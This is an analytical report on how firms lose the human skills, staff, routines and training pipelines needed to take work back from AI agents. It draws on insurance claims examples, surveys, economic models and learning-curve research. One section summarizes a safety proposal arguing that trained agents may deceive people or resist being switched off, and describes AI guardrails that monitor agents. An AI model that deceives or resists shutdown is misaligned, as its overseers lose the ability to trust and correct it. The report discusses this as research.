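# Erosion of human execution capacity after organizations restructure around AI agents

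## What execution capacity consists of and why a firm might need it back

An AI agent carries out multi-step work by taking actions itself, with little human input at each step. A firm that gives a task to agents may cut the staff who used to do it, keep a few people as supervisors, and stop maintaining its old routines. This may shrink its execution capacity, which is its ability to have its own people do the task to the required standard, volume and deadline. That matters if the firm ever wants to move the task from agents back to people, which this report calls a return. After a return, people could still use AI in an AI-advised workflow, where the AI supplies predictions, explanations or drafts and people decide and act. It is unclear how much a return would cost, since almost nobody has yet observed a firm making one.

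### A claims department with and without agents

In insurance, for example, employees called adjusters traditionally handle every part of a claim. Microsoft (2026), which sells AI to insurers, counts more than 30 million personal auto claims in the US in 2024. It estimates that adjusters typically needed one to three days per claim just to gather, read and interpret the documents.

Agents can now do much of this. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the German insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 for small claims over food that spoils in a power cut. Seven agents plan the workflow, monitor data security, check the customer's cover, look for a matching storm, search for signs of fraud, calculate the payout and write a summary for an employee, who decides on the payment. This final review comes less than five minutes after the customer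 files the claim. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants*, other systems at insurers can in many cases trigger payments themselves and send only the exceptions to adjusters.

If a firm gave work back to employees with AI advising them, the arrangement would probably resemble another Allianz product, the Insurance Copilot, which started with motor claims in Austria in 2024. It summarizes the file, flags discrepancies between the invoice and the description of the accident, and suggests next steps. According to Allianz, the claims handler verifies all this and makes the decision. But Allianz gave the Copilot to people who were already handling claims, so the example illustrates what employees need to do in an AI-advised workflow but provides little evidence about how to find such employees once they have gone.

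A department first needs enough people. Suppose 600 simple claims arrive each day (all figures here are invented). At two hours per claim, handling them by hand takes 1,200 hours, which requires 150 people working eight hours each. With agents handling the claims and people spending six minutes reviewing each one, review takes 60 hours, so the department keeps about eight people. If the agents then become unavailable, but an AI adviser halves the time a claim takes by hand, the department needs 75 people and has only about eight.

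It is unsettled how few people a firm needs to supervise its agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat this as a problem of span of control, the management-research term for the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. They ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate, and they expect the answer to depend on the task and on how important reliability is.

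The eight who remain may also lack individual skill, which includes both knowledge and the ability to apply it. An adjuster needs to know what a home contents policy covers, but also to be able to notice during a phone call that the story of a burglary is inconsistent. Someone who reads AI agents' summaries all day keeps using the policy rules but probably gets little practice at handling such calls. Firms can slow this loss of skill. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* explains that in the food-spoilage system, experienced handlers take over potential rejections and employees are trained to challenge the AI's recommendations. Handlers therefore keep some practice, though on an unusual selection of cases.

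Process knowledge is knowledge of how people in an organization really do a task, including the steps, the exceptions and who knows what. It belongs more to the organization than to any one employee. A good adjuster hired from a rival brings skill but doesn't know which repair shop tends to send its invoices twice, or who in the legal department remembers how the firm handled the last flood. Little of this is written in a manual. In a survey of more than 1,300 executives by the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), summarized in Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, 44% said that important information stays inside individual departments or is scattered across documentation. The executives described this as an obstacle for AI systems, but it would hinder people returning to the work just as much. After agents have run a process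 for a few years, its current version may exist mainly in their instructions and logs, while the version people remember is out of date.

Execution capacity also includes the training pipeline, through which junior staff become experts by doing simpler work first. Nemo takes over food-spoilage claims of up to 500 Australian dollars, and Allianz is exploring agents for travel delays and simple auto claims next. Allianz argues that this frees its staff for complex cases, which seems right for its present staff, but simple claims are also where beginners would naturally start. Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, makes the same point about software in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*. He argues that senior engineers often work faster and better with AI, while the same systems can harm younger workers, who benefit from working alongside experts. A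 firm may not notice for years that its pipeline has stopped producing new experts, because its existing ones are still working.

People also need tools and permissions. Tomašev and colleagues list tools and data access permissions alongside human capabilities as resources a task requires, and they define delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the work itself. When work returns to people, they need all of these back. An adjuster needs a screen where she can open the claim, a login, a payment approval limit, and a manager who answers for the result. This is probably the easiest part of execution capacity to restore, but if the firm has switched off the old claims software, 75 skilled people can sit idle.

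### Reasons to want people back

Agents can break down, or a provider can withdraw them, as developers did with some models in 2026. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 400 US chief executives, and about seven in ten named a lack of reliable access to AI and of progress in the technology as the greatest risk of disruption over the next three years. InfoCom's *Οι AI agents αποδίδουν, αλλά λίγοι Αμερικανοί CEOs βλέπουν ριζικές αλλαγές* (2026), a Greek report on the survey, mentions outages of models that firms have built into their processes, and limits on computing power. A firm could often switch to another provider's agents, which should be easier than returning the work to people, but few firms have prepared even for that. Sostav reports that in the TCS survey, 90% of executives said the ability to work with different models and providers mattered to their investment decisions,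 but only 7% of companies had a company-wide plan for keeping operations going through a change of provider.

Cost is another reason a firm might need its execution capacity back. *The state of AI in 2026*, the annual survey of the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that about one organization in five limits its use of AI because of operating costs, including charges for tokens, the units of text that models read and write. Prices per token have fallen, but firms' token use has grown faster. Still, 60% of respondents expected their organizations to raise AI investment in the next year, and limiting AI use is a much smaller step than handing tasks back to people. Cost could matter more where mistakes are serious. Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring of agents is expensive and may make people the cheaper choice for high-consequence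 tasks in critical domains.

A firm or regulator may also judge agents unsafe, and there are possible signs of growing caution in software. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the news site VentureBeat of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% either let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated checks alone or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The drop may partly reflect who happened to answer, so I would not read a trend into it. Restoring a human approval step is also a much smaller change than returning the work to people, since the agent still carries out the task.

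### The Scientist AI proposal

The most ambitious case for AI that advises without acting comes from AI safety research. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual training methods, imitating humans and maximizing rewards, can produce agents that deceive people or resist being switched off. They also argue that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to rule out such behaviour. Their proposed alternative, Scientist AI, estimates and explains but does not act.

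The design has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, favouring short theories that predict the data well. An inference machine then answers questions with probabilities, averaging over the competing theories instead of relying on one. To keep the system from becoming an agent, its training objective would not depend on what happens in the real world. It would start each query without memory of earlier ones. Users could also ask questions on the assumption that the answer will not influence events, which is meant to prevent self-fulfilling predictions.

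The paper's account of scientific research shows most clearly what this leaves to people. The Scientist AI holds a range of theories and proposes the experiments most likely to decide between them. Humans then perform or simulate the experiments, and the results go back into the data. A similar system in insurance, to extend the paper's example, could estimate the probability that a claim is fraudulent and give its reasons, but employees would still have to phone the customer, decide the claim, and release the money. Scientists who adopt such a tool already know how to run a laboratory, whereas a claims department that has relied on agents for five years may no longer have anyone who can do this work.

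Whether a system advises or acts also depends on the people who use it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a system that only answers questions affects the world through users who act on the answers. They also warn that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal and telling it what happened after each action. If clerks approve every recommendation unread, they are carrying out the system's decisions in something close to that loop, and their department would have enough people but very little skill.

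The Scientist AI paper also proposes using the system to research how to build more capable AI safely and as a guardrail on agents. With the guardrail, agents keep doing the work, so the firm doesn't have to return it to people. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if the risk exceeds a threshold. It can also pass difficult cases to humans, so the firm would still want some competent people, though far fewer than the full task requires. The paper suggests adapting existing language models as guardrails in the short term, with the full Scientist AI as a long-term research goal. A firm could therefore adopt a guardrail well before a Scientist AI is available to advise its staff.

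### How much time, and how many firms

A firm may have to return work from agents to people suddenly, or it may have several years to do so. If agents disappear overnight, the firm has only the people now on its payroll, with the skills and logins they already have. New recruits arrive too late to help with the first backlog. In a return planned over several years, the firm can recruit and train while agents keep doing the work, and it can compare people's decisions with the agents' before relying on the people. The firm pays for both during that time, but it can rebuild the training pipeline, which is not possible under an emergency plan.

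The difficulty of giving up agents also depends on whether other firms give them up at the same time. A single insurer that does so can hire adjusters from its competitors or contract the work out, but those competitors still have their agents and perhaps lower costs. If a regulator bars agents from the whole industry, or one provider's outage hits most insurers at once, this disadvantage largely disappears, but the insurers all need the same adjusters, and nobody has been training new ones. A general move from agents to something like Scientist AI would put whole industries in this position, and how much warning they had would depend on how the move came about.

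### How far firms have delegated

Most firms have not yet delegated so much work to agents that taking it back would be a large undertaking. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 and defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own. Among organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organizations stayed at 22%. Across all industries, no more than 12% of organizations were scaling agents in any single function.

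Surveys that ask stricter questions find lower numbers. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 15% of 501 US business leaders had deployed coordinated groups of agents at scale. In the TCS survey, according to Sostav, 10% of organizations let agents make decisions in several functions without human approval. Use is still growing, though. According to newmoney's *KPMG*, 34% of executives in KPMG's quarterly survey of 20 countries reported significant use of agents by their workforce in the third quarter of 2026, up from 25% in the first. Nearly all these numbers come from consultancies that sell AI services and reflect what managers believe about their firms, so they are better for rough magnitudes than for fine comparisons.

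Organizations can use AI without removing the people who did the work. In the McKinsey survey, 89% of respondents said their organizations regularly use AI, but only 14% of those at AI-using organizations said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year. A year earlier, 32% had expected such a decline. Now 39% expect one in the coming year, which may also prove too high. By contrast, about nine in ten US chief executives surveyed by KPMG expect to employ more people within three years, according to InfoCom.

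Headcount is an incomplete guide to execution capacity because a firm can keep its staff and still lose the old way of working. Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the organizations with the largest gains from AI had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of it, compared with a quarter of the rest. According to News Anyway, 31% of the Deloitte respondents think their organizations will have rebuilt their processes around agents by 2028, and 74% think they will have done so by 2030. By then, 61% believe agents will run most of their processes with little or no human involvement.

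## Why capacity declines and why firms let it go

When a firm rebuilds a workflow around agents, its people stop practising the old one. Research on automation, much of it older than AI agents, explains what happens to unused skills and routines. Economists have mostly asked why a firm that could foresee the loss might still accept it.

### Skills and routines that nobody practises

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the routine part of a task and leaves a human operator to step in when the machine can't handle a case. The operator then does the task only when it is hardest, and without the practice that routine work used to provide. More reliable automation leaves the operator with even less practice, because they step in less often.

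This is a case of skill erosion, in which a person loses the ability to do a task, or never develops it, because a machine does the task. The erosion is latent if nobody notices it while the automation keeps working. An adjuster who now only reviews agents' summaries may believe she could still question a customer about a burglary, and her manager may believe it too, because nothing in her daily work would show otherwise.

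Tomašev and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents. They add that people may also lose the ability to judge whether a task has gone well, so the loss would weaken supervision as well as execution.

Bainbridge's argument depends on skills fading fast enough to matter, which experiments can test. It also depends on routine cases being good practice for hard ones, which probably varies by type of claim. An adjuster who has handled a thousand ordinary burglaries will spot a fabricated one more easily, but even many claims for spoiled food teach little about a disputed house fire.

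To counter this decline, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that would otherwise go to agents. They also suggest that experts explain their judgments in detail or write down beforehand how a decision might fail. For junior staff, they propose software that tracks each person's progress and assigns tasks at the edge of their ability. Agents would supply templates at first and withdraw them as the person improves. Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested these measures.

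The number of extra staff required depends on how much practice people need. In the invented claims department of the previous section, which receives 600 claims a day, handling 2% of them by hand would take 24 hours of work a day, or three extra full-time employees. With the eight existing reviewers, about eleven people could stay in practice. This would help preserve skill, but the department would still have far fewer than the 75 people needed for a full return to human handling with AI advice.

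In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that organizations remember their routines largely by performing them. In a claims department, for example, an adjuster knows when an invoice looks odd enough to send to the legal department, and someone there knows what to check and whom to phone. Each person's part depends on cues from the others, so a firm could keep all these employees and still lose the routine if they stopped performing it together. If so, a firm should be less productive after a long interruption than before it. Researchers have looked for this effect in the learning curve, which is the fall in unit cost as an organization gains experience.

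Removing an AI system doesn't automatically restore the old routine. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for the effects of an AI system that persist after an organization withdraws it. Two of the six kinds are directly relevant to restoring human work. Capability debris is the missing human judgment and expertise, which organizations tend to assume will return on their own. Procedural debris consists of workflows built around the AI that people still follow. For example, an insurer might switch off its fraud agent but keep the agent's risk categories and escalation rules, so employees manually follow a process suited to a machine.

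Frimpong's own cases offer little evidence on capability. Amazon developed an experimental hiring tool between 2014 and 2017 and dropped it because it penalized women's applications, but Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect on the company's recruiters is an inference. The other case is the Dutch tax authority's algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. A parliamentary inquiry documented the aftermath, including about 26,000 wrongly accused families, and the government resigned in January 2021. This is strong evidence of lasting harm and lost legitimacy, but it doesn't show whether tax officials had become worse at assessing claims. For capability debris, Frimpong relies on earlier automation research, including a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of an accounting firm where several kinds of decline reinforced each other.

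### Why managers may not notice

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, explains how a firm could lose capacity without anyone intending it. AI output looks like the work of skilled people, so managers conclude that the AI has replaced the skill itself, which Rohde calls capability masking. They then hire less and rely more on outside AI providers. People must still check the output, but over time experienced staff leave and fewer juniors replace them. Rohde compares this to debt because the firm keeps up its output now by weakening the skills it will need later.

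Managers have an incentive to make this mistake. The savings from a hiring freeze appear in this quarter's accounts, but a shortage of experienced staff in five years will be hard to trace to any one decision, and the manager who made it may have moved on.

Rohde describes the paper as a conceptual synthesis without new data. The most direct measurement it draws on is a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks in their own large code repositories when they used AI, yet believed it had made them faster. This supports the idea of masking, because even experts misjudged AI's effect on their speed. However, the trial did not measure whether they lost skill, and the 19% figure comes from tools that were already old by late 2026.

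Rohde also accepts that AI can complement skilled people where human review stays in place, so the argument applies to firms that use AI as a reason to cut staff and training. Such a firm could catch the problem early by checking whether the number of people who understand its systems is rising or falling.

### The training pipeline

Even a firm that sees the decline coming may not want to pay for training. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm has little reason to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. According to Luis Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, employers get around this by having juniors bring in revenue while they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI does the contract review, the firm loses the income that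 paid for the training.

Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* models this bargain mathematically. It assumes that an apprentice can neither pay for training upfront nor credibly promise to pay later, so she pays by working for less than her output is worth. AI does the simplest work almost for free, which raises the level of skill at which an apprentice becomes useful, but it can also raise what a fully trained person produces. Whether the apprenticeship is worthwhile depends on the ratio between a trained person's output and the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), a ratio above e (about 2.72) guarantees that it is.

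A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose the apprentice works unpaid and can leave at any time with the skill she has so far. If the interest rate is r, the master can keep her by letting her yearly output grow at rate r until it reaches the fully trained level, c. If she starts at output x, training lasts ln(c/x)/r years. Discounting exactly offsets the growth in her output, so the master's profit in today's money is x times the length of training:

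profit = x · ln(c/x) / r

An apprentice's work is nearly worthless if she starts at a low level, but starting her higher shortens the training. Profit is highest at a starting level of x = c/e, so the master teaches her that much at once and the rest gradually. If the AI's level is below c/e, meaning the ratio of c to that level exceeds e, the master would have started her above it anyway, and AI does not make the bargain less valuable.

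Suppose a trained lawyer produces $400,000 a year, which makes the best starting level about $147,000. If AI takes over all work up to a level of $250,000, training lasts less than half as long and the partner's profit falls by about 20%. If AI also raises the trained lawyer's output to $600,000, the partner's profit is almost 50% higher than before AI, even though the ratio of the lawyer's output to the AI's level is only 2.4. A ratio above e (about 2.72) is enough for the apprenticeship to survive, but this example shows that it isn't necessary.

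For insurers, this suggests that the pipeline will fail in only some kinds of work. On small food-spoilage claims, an expert with AI probably produces little more than the agents do alone. On disputed commercial losses, the expert may add much more, but an insurer still needs beginners who can start at that level.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies who trains whom across a whole economy. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in tacit knowledge, practical skill they can't fully put into words, and each novice acquires the skill of the one expert she works with. Novices can't borrow to pay for a better mentor and can't accept a wage below zero, so they can offer a mentor only their labour.

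Suppose each expert needs five units of routine work done in order to produce, and machines can do one of them, so the expert hires four novices to do the rest. Since there are as many experts as novices, only the best quarter of experts produce anything, and they train the whole next generation. If machines learn to do a second unit, each expert hires three novices, and the best third of experts do the training. Output rises immediately, because machines do the routine work better and more experts are active. But some novices now learn from weaker experts and later become weaker mentors themselves. Ide shows that growth, and even the combined welfare of present and future generations, can therefore fall.

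Every novice in this example still has a job, so a firm or an industry could lose expertise with no decline in junior staff, because its best people train fewer of them. Experts can also end up training more novices in total, if automation saves them enough supervision time. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues (2026) in which younger engineers got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they worked near experienced colleagues. This supports the assumption about learning, though Ide notes that direct evidence of technology moving novices to weaker mentors is scarce.

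Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, assume instead that people learn from the tasks they perform. In their model, workers gain skill faster when more tasks are left to people, and they eventually become managers. Managers use their skill and AI to create and maintain new tasks. Cheaper AI therefore removes entry-level work but also helps managers create more of it.

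If workers can learn a lot on the job, the model can produce two different outcomes from the same starting conditions. In one, firms automate little, workers learn quickly, and cheaper AI makes people better off. In the other, firms automate heavily, and cheaper AI pushes the economy towards a trap in which machines do all entry-level work and nobody learns on the job. Firms earn roughly the same profits in both, so they would see little warning in their accounts. Each firm is also too small to affect how much workers across the industry learn, so it ignores industry-wide learning when deciding what to automate.

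Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing, at the same rate, spending on maintaining the range of tasks. A general tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage the creation of new work. These results come from a model, which they illustrate with numerical examples. Payroll data show weaker junior employment in AI-exposed jobs, but that alone isn't enough to tell which of the two outcomes an economy is heading for.

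Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that good decisions need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case, and that the same effort produces both. An adjuster who investigates a suspicious claim learns whether this customer is lying and also learns something about how fraud works, which her colleagues can use. If an agent tells her the answer, she has less reason to investigate, and shared knowledge grows more slowly.

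In the model, each person benefits from the agent's advice at first. But if people cut back their effort readily enough and the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, general knowledge eventually disappears, while everyone still receives good advice about their own case. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, a more accurate AI makes people worse off in the long run. Better sharing of what people have learned always helps, and deliberately making the AI's recommendations less precise can prevent the loss of general knowledge.

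In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical cohorts without overlapping generations, and argues that including an older generation would change the results about stability. This criticism seems fair, since older workers pass on what they know. A firm has the same protection only while it employs its veterans and gives them someone to teach.

The model also describes individuals whom nobody coordinates. A firm's managers can pay people to keep investigating claims even when the agent's answer is good enough, so a firm can avoid an internal collapse if it recognizes the danger and decides that preventing it is worth the expense.

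### The price of a practised reserve

Suppose a firm can keep a small group of people in practice for $0.75 million a year. Each year there is a 3% chance of a failure that requires them. Without them, the failure would cost the firm $20 million and cost others, such as customers waiting for payments, another $10 million. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the group would prevent the whole loss.

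The firm's expected yearly loss without the reserve is 3% of $20 million, or $0.6 million. This is less than the reserve costs, so the firm drops it. But the expected loss to everyone is 3% of $30 million, or $0.9 million, so society would be better off if the firm kept it.

| Yearly chance of needing the reserve | Expected loss to the firm | Expected loss to everyone | Firm keeps it | Society would keep it |
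|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.4m | $0.6m | No | No |
| 3% | $0.6m | $0.9m | No | Yes |
| 4% | $0.8m | $1.2m | Yes | Yes |

The firm breaks even at 3.75% ($0.75 million divided by $20 million) and society at 2.5%. Their interests conflict only between these two values. At 3%, either a subsidy of $0.15 million a year or a rule making the firm liable for half of the harm to others would make up the difference.

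Hardly anyone could estimate the probability this precisely. If the true chance of failure is 2% a year, a firm has a 94% chance of getting through its first three years without one, and at 4% it has an 88% chance. Three years without a failure therefore give a manager almost no evidence about whether to keep the reserve, though they probably make the reserve look like waste.

If the reserve prevents only half the loss, both break-even points double, and at a 3% probability the reserve is no longer worth its cost even to society. If the firm would go bankrupt after losing $12 million, its owners count only that much of the loss, and they would pay for the reserve only if the probability were at least 6.25%. The example also omits the effect that Afrouzi and colleagues study, which is that people who stay in practice learn skills that other firms can later use. Including it would widen the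 gap between the firm's interest and society's.

### Obsolete skills and recorded knowledge

Some of the skills a firm loses are obsolete. Nobody needs to preserve the ability to copy figures from a paper invoice into a form, for example. A similar point applies to careers, because in the model of Afrouzi and colleagues, workers who lose old tasks can learn from new ones.

A skill that employees don't use while agents are working may become essential when the agents stop. Before dropping it, a firm should ask whether employees would need it if AI only advised them. They wouldn't need to copy invoices, since the AI could read them, but they would still need to question customers and decide disputed claims. Giving employees new tasks doesn't necessarily preserve these skills, because learning to supervise agents doesn't teach someone to do the agents' work. Organizations can also depend on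 a technology long after it looks outdated. Rohde cites US Government Accountability Office reports that federal agencies still run critical systems in old programming languages such as COBOL, and that a shortage of people who know these languages creates risks and makes modernization more expensive.

A more serious objection is that agents might preserve process knowledge better than people did. Employees write little of it down, whereas an agent needs instructions and can log every step. After five years, a firm might have a far more complete record of its claims process than it had when people ran it.

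Whether it does will depend partly on the employees who supply the knowledge. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how willing they are to do so. An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions, examples and other resources that guides an agent through a type of work. In the study, 61 professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing completed a simulated task from their field, such as responding to an employee's private complaint about a manager. They explained their decisions and answered questions from simulated coworkers, and a language model then extracted reusable knowledge from what they had written.

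After checking the result, each participant decided whether to let an organization reuse it. Of the 31 told that human professionals would use the material, 30 agreed (96.8%), compared with 23 of the 30 told that AI systems would use it (76.7%). Those in the AI group expected to lose more control and more of the influence their expertise gave them.

Most people were willing to share, but the quarter who refused could matter a great deal if only they know how certain exceptions work. Those who agreed to AI reuse shared conversations least often, perhaps because they contained sensitive information. In a real firm, conversations would contain much of the knowledge about who knows what. But the sample was small, and participants were deciding whether to share about an hour's work from a simulation. Employees who fear for their jobs might refuse more often, or agree and leave things out.

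Song and colleagues measured willingness to share, but not whether another person could do the work from the extracted skill, which a firm would need if it returned the work to people. They cite earlier research showing that people can often perform a task without being able to describe everything they do, and that written knowledge is hard to use without its context. A log may record that an agent sent a claim to the legal department without recording why an experienced adjuster would have been suspicious. It may also describe steps that are easy for software but impractical for people, such as comparing every invoice with ten thousand others.

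Good records would still make it easier to return to human processing. New recruits could study real cases, and an AI adviser could answer questions about past decisions. A firm that wants this benefit should keep the records somewhere it can reach without the agents or their provider, and occasionally have people try to process a claim using those records.

### Returning alone

Even a firm that has preserved its skills and records has to compete with rivals that still use agents. Suppose an employee in the department with 600 claims a day costs $60 an hour. With AI advice, a person handles a claim in one hour, for $60. A rival spends $6 on six minutes of human review and, say, $4 on running its agents. The firm that returns to human work pays $50 more per claim, or $7.5 million over 250 working days. This is ten times the yearly cost of the reserve in the earlier example, and the firm would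 pay it every year that its rivals kept their agents.

The real difference could be much smaller if, for example, agents make expensive mistakes or customers will pay more to deal with a person. Nobody appears to have measured it for a firm that gave up AI agents. Rohde argues that competition and capital markets reward quick savings more reliably than investment in training. That would make it hard for a firm to justify going back to human workers to its shareholders if its competitors did not do the same, but Rohde does not estimate the cost.

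The firm would also face Becker's problem again. It would pay to train adjusters, and its rivals could hire the best of them to supervise agents or handle the cases that agents can't. But if other insurers no longer offer beginners real claims work, ambitious beginners might accept lower pay to learn at this firm. Ide's model supports this possibility, since its novices accept lower wages to work with better experts, provided they expect the expertise to be valuable later.

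## How fast organizations forget, from production records

Researchers have tested Nelson and Winter's idea about routines in the records of shipyards, aircraft plants, pizza shops and ambulance companies. They look for organizational forgetting, a decline in productivity at a task because past experience loses its effect. Some find that a firm keeps nearly all its experience from one year to the next, while others find that it keeps almost none. Part of this difference is probably real, since some work depends more on recent practice than other work. The rest arises because many other things raise costs in ways that are easy to mistake for forgetting.

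### The learning curve with forgetting added

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that aircraft factories needed less labour per plane as they built more planes. Engineers came to speak of a 20% learning curve, on which every doubling of total past output cuts labour per unit by 20%. Others call the same thing an 80% curve, because 80% of the cost remains. The formula is

unit cost = A · K^(−b)

where K is experience, counted as the number of units produced so far, A is the cost of the first unit, and b describes how steeply cost falls. For an 80% curve, b is about 0.32. A claims department on this curve that took two hours per claim after its first 1,000 claims would take 1.6 hours after 2,000 and about 1.3 hours after 4,000.

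In this version, a unit produced twenty years ago counts as much as one produced last week. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in a 1990 study of the American shipyards that built cargo vessels called Liberty ships during the Second World War. They let experience depreciate:

K(t) = λ · K(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here q is output and λ is the retention rate, the share of the stock of experience that survives from one period to the next. If λ is 1, no experience is lost and the formula is the ordinary learning curve. If λ is 0.96 a month, the firm loses 4% of its stock each month and has 61% left after a year without production.

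With λ below 1, a firm that produces at a steady rate eventually stops improving, because each month's new experience only replaces what the firm forgets. The stock of experience settles at q/(1−λ), which is 25 months of output if λ is 0.96 and four months if λ is 0.75.

Researchers cannot observe K directly, so they estimate it from records of output and labour hours. For any trial value of λ, they can calculate K in every month and check how well the formula predicts the hours. A computer searches for the values of λ and b that together fit best. Most of the information comes from uneven production. If hours per unit are higher after a slow year than before it, a λ below 1 will fit better than a λ of 1.

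Learning and forgetting are hard to separate when production is steady. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, points out that the same smooth records could fit a 20% learning rate without forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. Productivity can also affect output, as well as the reverse, because a factory that happens to be productive can charge less and therefore sell more. Benkard handles this by using changes in output that he can trace to outside conditions, such as world economic growth and the price of oil.

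### Ships, pizzas and airliners

Argote and her colleagues estimated that the shipyards lost 15% to 25% of their experience a month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post by kingcnut that quotes César Hidalgo. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would keep between 3% and 14% of its experience after a year.

Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, collected weekly data over a year and a half from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, owned by ten franchisees of one corporation. Unit costs fell as the stores gained experience, but only about 47% of a store's stock of experience remained after a month. At that rate, roughly one part in 8,000 would survive a year, which seems too little even for a store that had closed for the whole year. The estimate may partly reflect things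 that do change within weeks, such as how well a particular crew works together.

Benkard's study of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar has much more detailed data. Lockheed built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984, and its output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Direct labour fell to 226,000 hours for the 112th plane, about a sixth of what the first took. It then rose to a second peak with the 181st plane in March 1980.

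Benkard attributes that rise to Lockheed losing experienced workers when it cut production and having to train others when orders returned. The union contract made this worse. Senior employees could take over junior colleagues' jobs during layoffs and had first claim on better jobs when vacancies appeared, so one opening could change the work of as many as ten people. An ordinary learning curve can't produce the rise. Keeping idle workers on the payroll through the slump doesn't seem to explain it either, because hours per plane would then have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again.

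Benkard estimates that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from month to month, or 61% over a year. Adding forgetting to the learning curve explained roughly three-quarters of the variation that the curve alone had not. The model also fits both the long fall in hours and the later rise, even though it has few parameters.

Forgetting can also affect the quality of an organization's work, which unit cost may not reveal. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and finds that forgetting affects the gains from them. An insurer whose cost per claim looked normal after it returned to human processing could still be paying the wrong claims.

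### What can look like forgetting

A change in product mix can raise labour hours even if the workforce remembers everything. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and a different cargo compartment, alongside the older models. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of experience with one type carried over to the other, so the first -500 took about 25% more labour than an older model would have. When he ignores this difference, some of that extra labour is counted as forgetting, and his estimate of monthly retention drops from 0.96 to 0.952, which lowers the share of experience left after a year from 61% to 55%.

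The shipyard estimates have fared worse. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from original documents in the US National Archives, which allowed him to control for differences between the ships. He found much lower rates of forgetting, which he concluded "may well be zero". A passage from Hidalgo, quoted by kingcnut, gives Thompson's rate as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave roughly half to two-thirds of the experience after a year. Either way, the original estimate of 15% to 25% looks far too high.

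In an earlier study of the same shipyards, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) found that estimates of the learning rate changed once he counted spending on physical capital, and that the yards had achieved part of their productivity growth by building worse ships. Researchers who misjudge how fast a yard learned will probably also misjudge how much it forgot, because they estimate λ and b from the same labour hours.

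Another challenge comes from Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*. Two of these economists had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in the 1980s. They built a model that includes strikes, parts shortages, and airliners out of service for repairs, as Clement (2011) explains in *Is forgetting a problem?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Repairs matter because an airline may demand that the manufacturer take parts from unfinished planes. The model tracks MD-80 costs closely, including a rise while output was growing, without assuming organizational forgetting.

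This is a serious problem for Benkard's estimate, because a manufacturer that increases production quickly may run short of parts just as it takes on inexperienced workers. Benkard tested whether the 1977 strike or the strain of changing output could explain the rise in hours and found that they added little, but he had very little data on materials. Kleiner and colleagues had no records of Lockheed's parts shortages, so they used a substitute measure for the L-1011, the plane Benkard studied. Their case is therefore stronger for the MD-80. It seems fair to treat a loss of 4% a month as the upper end of what Lockheed plausibly forgot.

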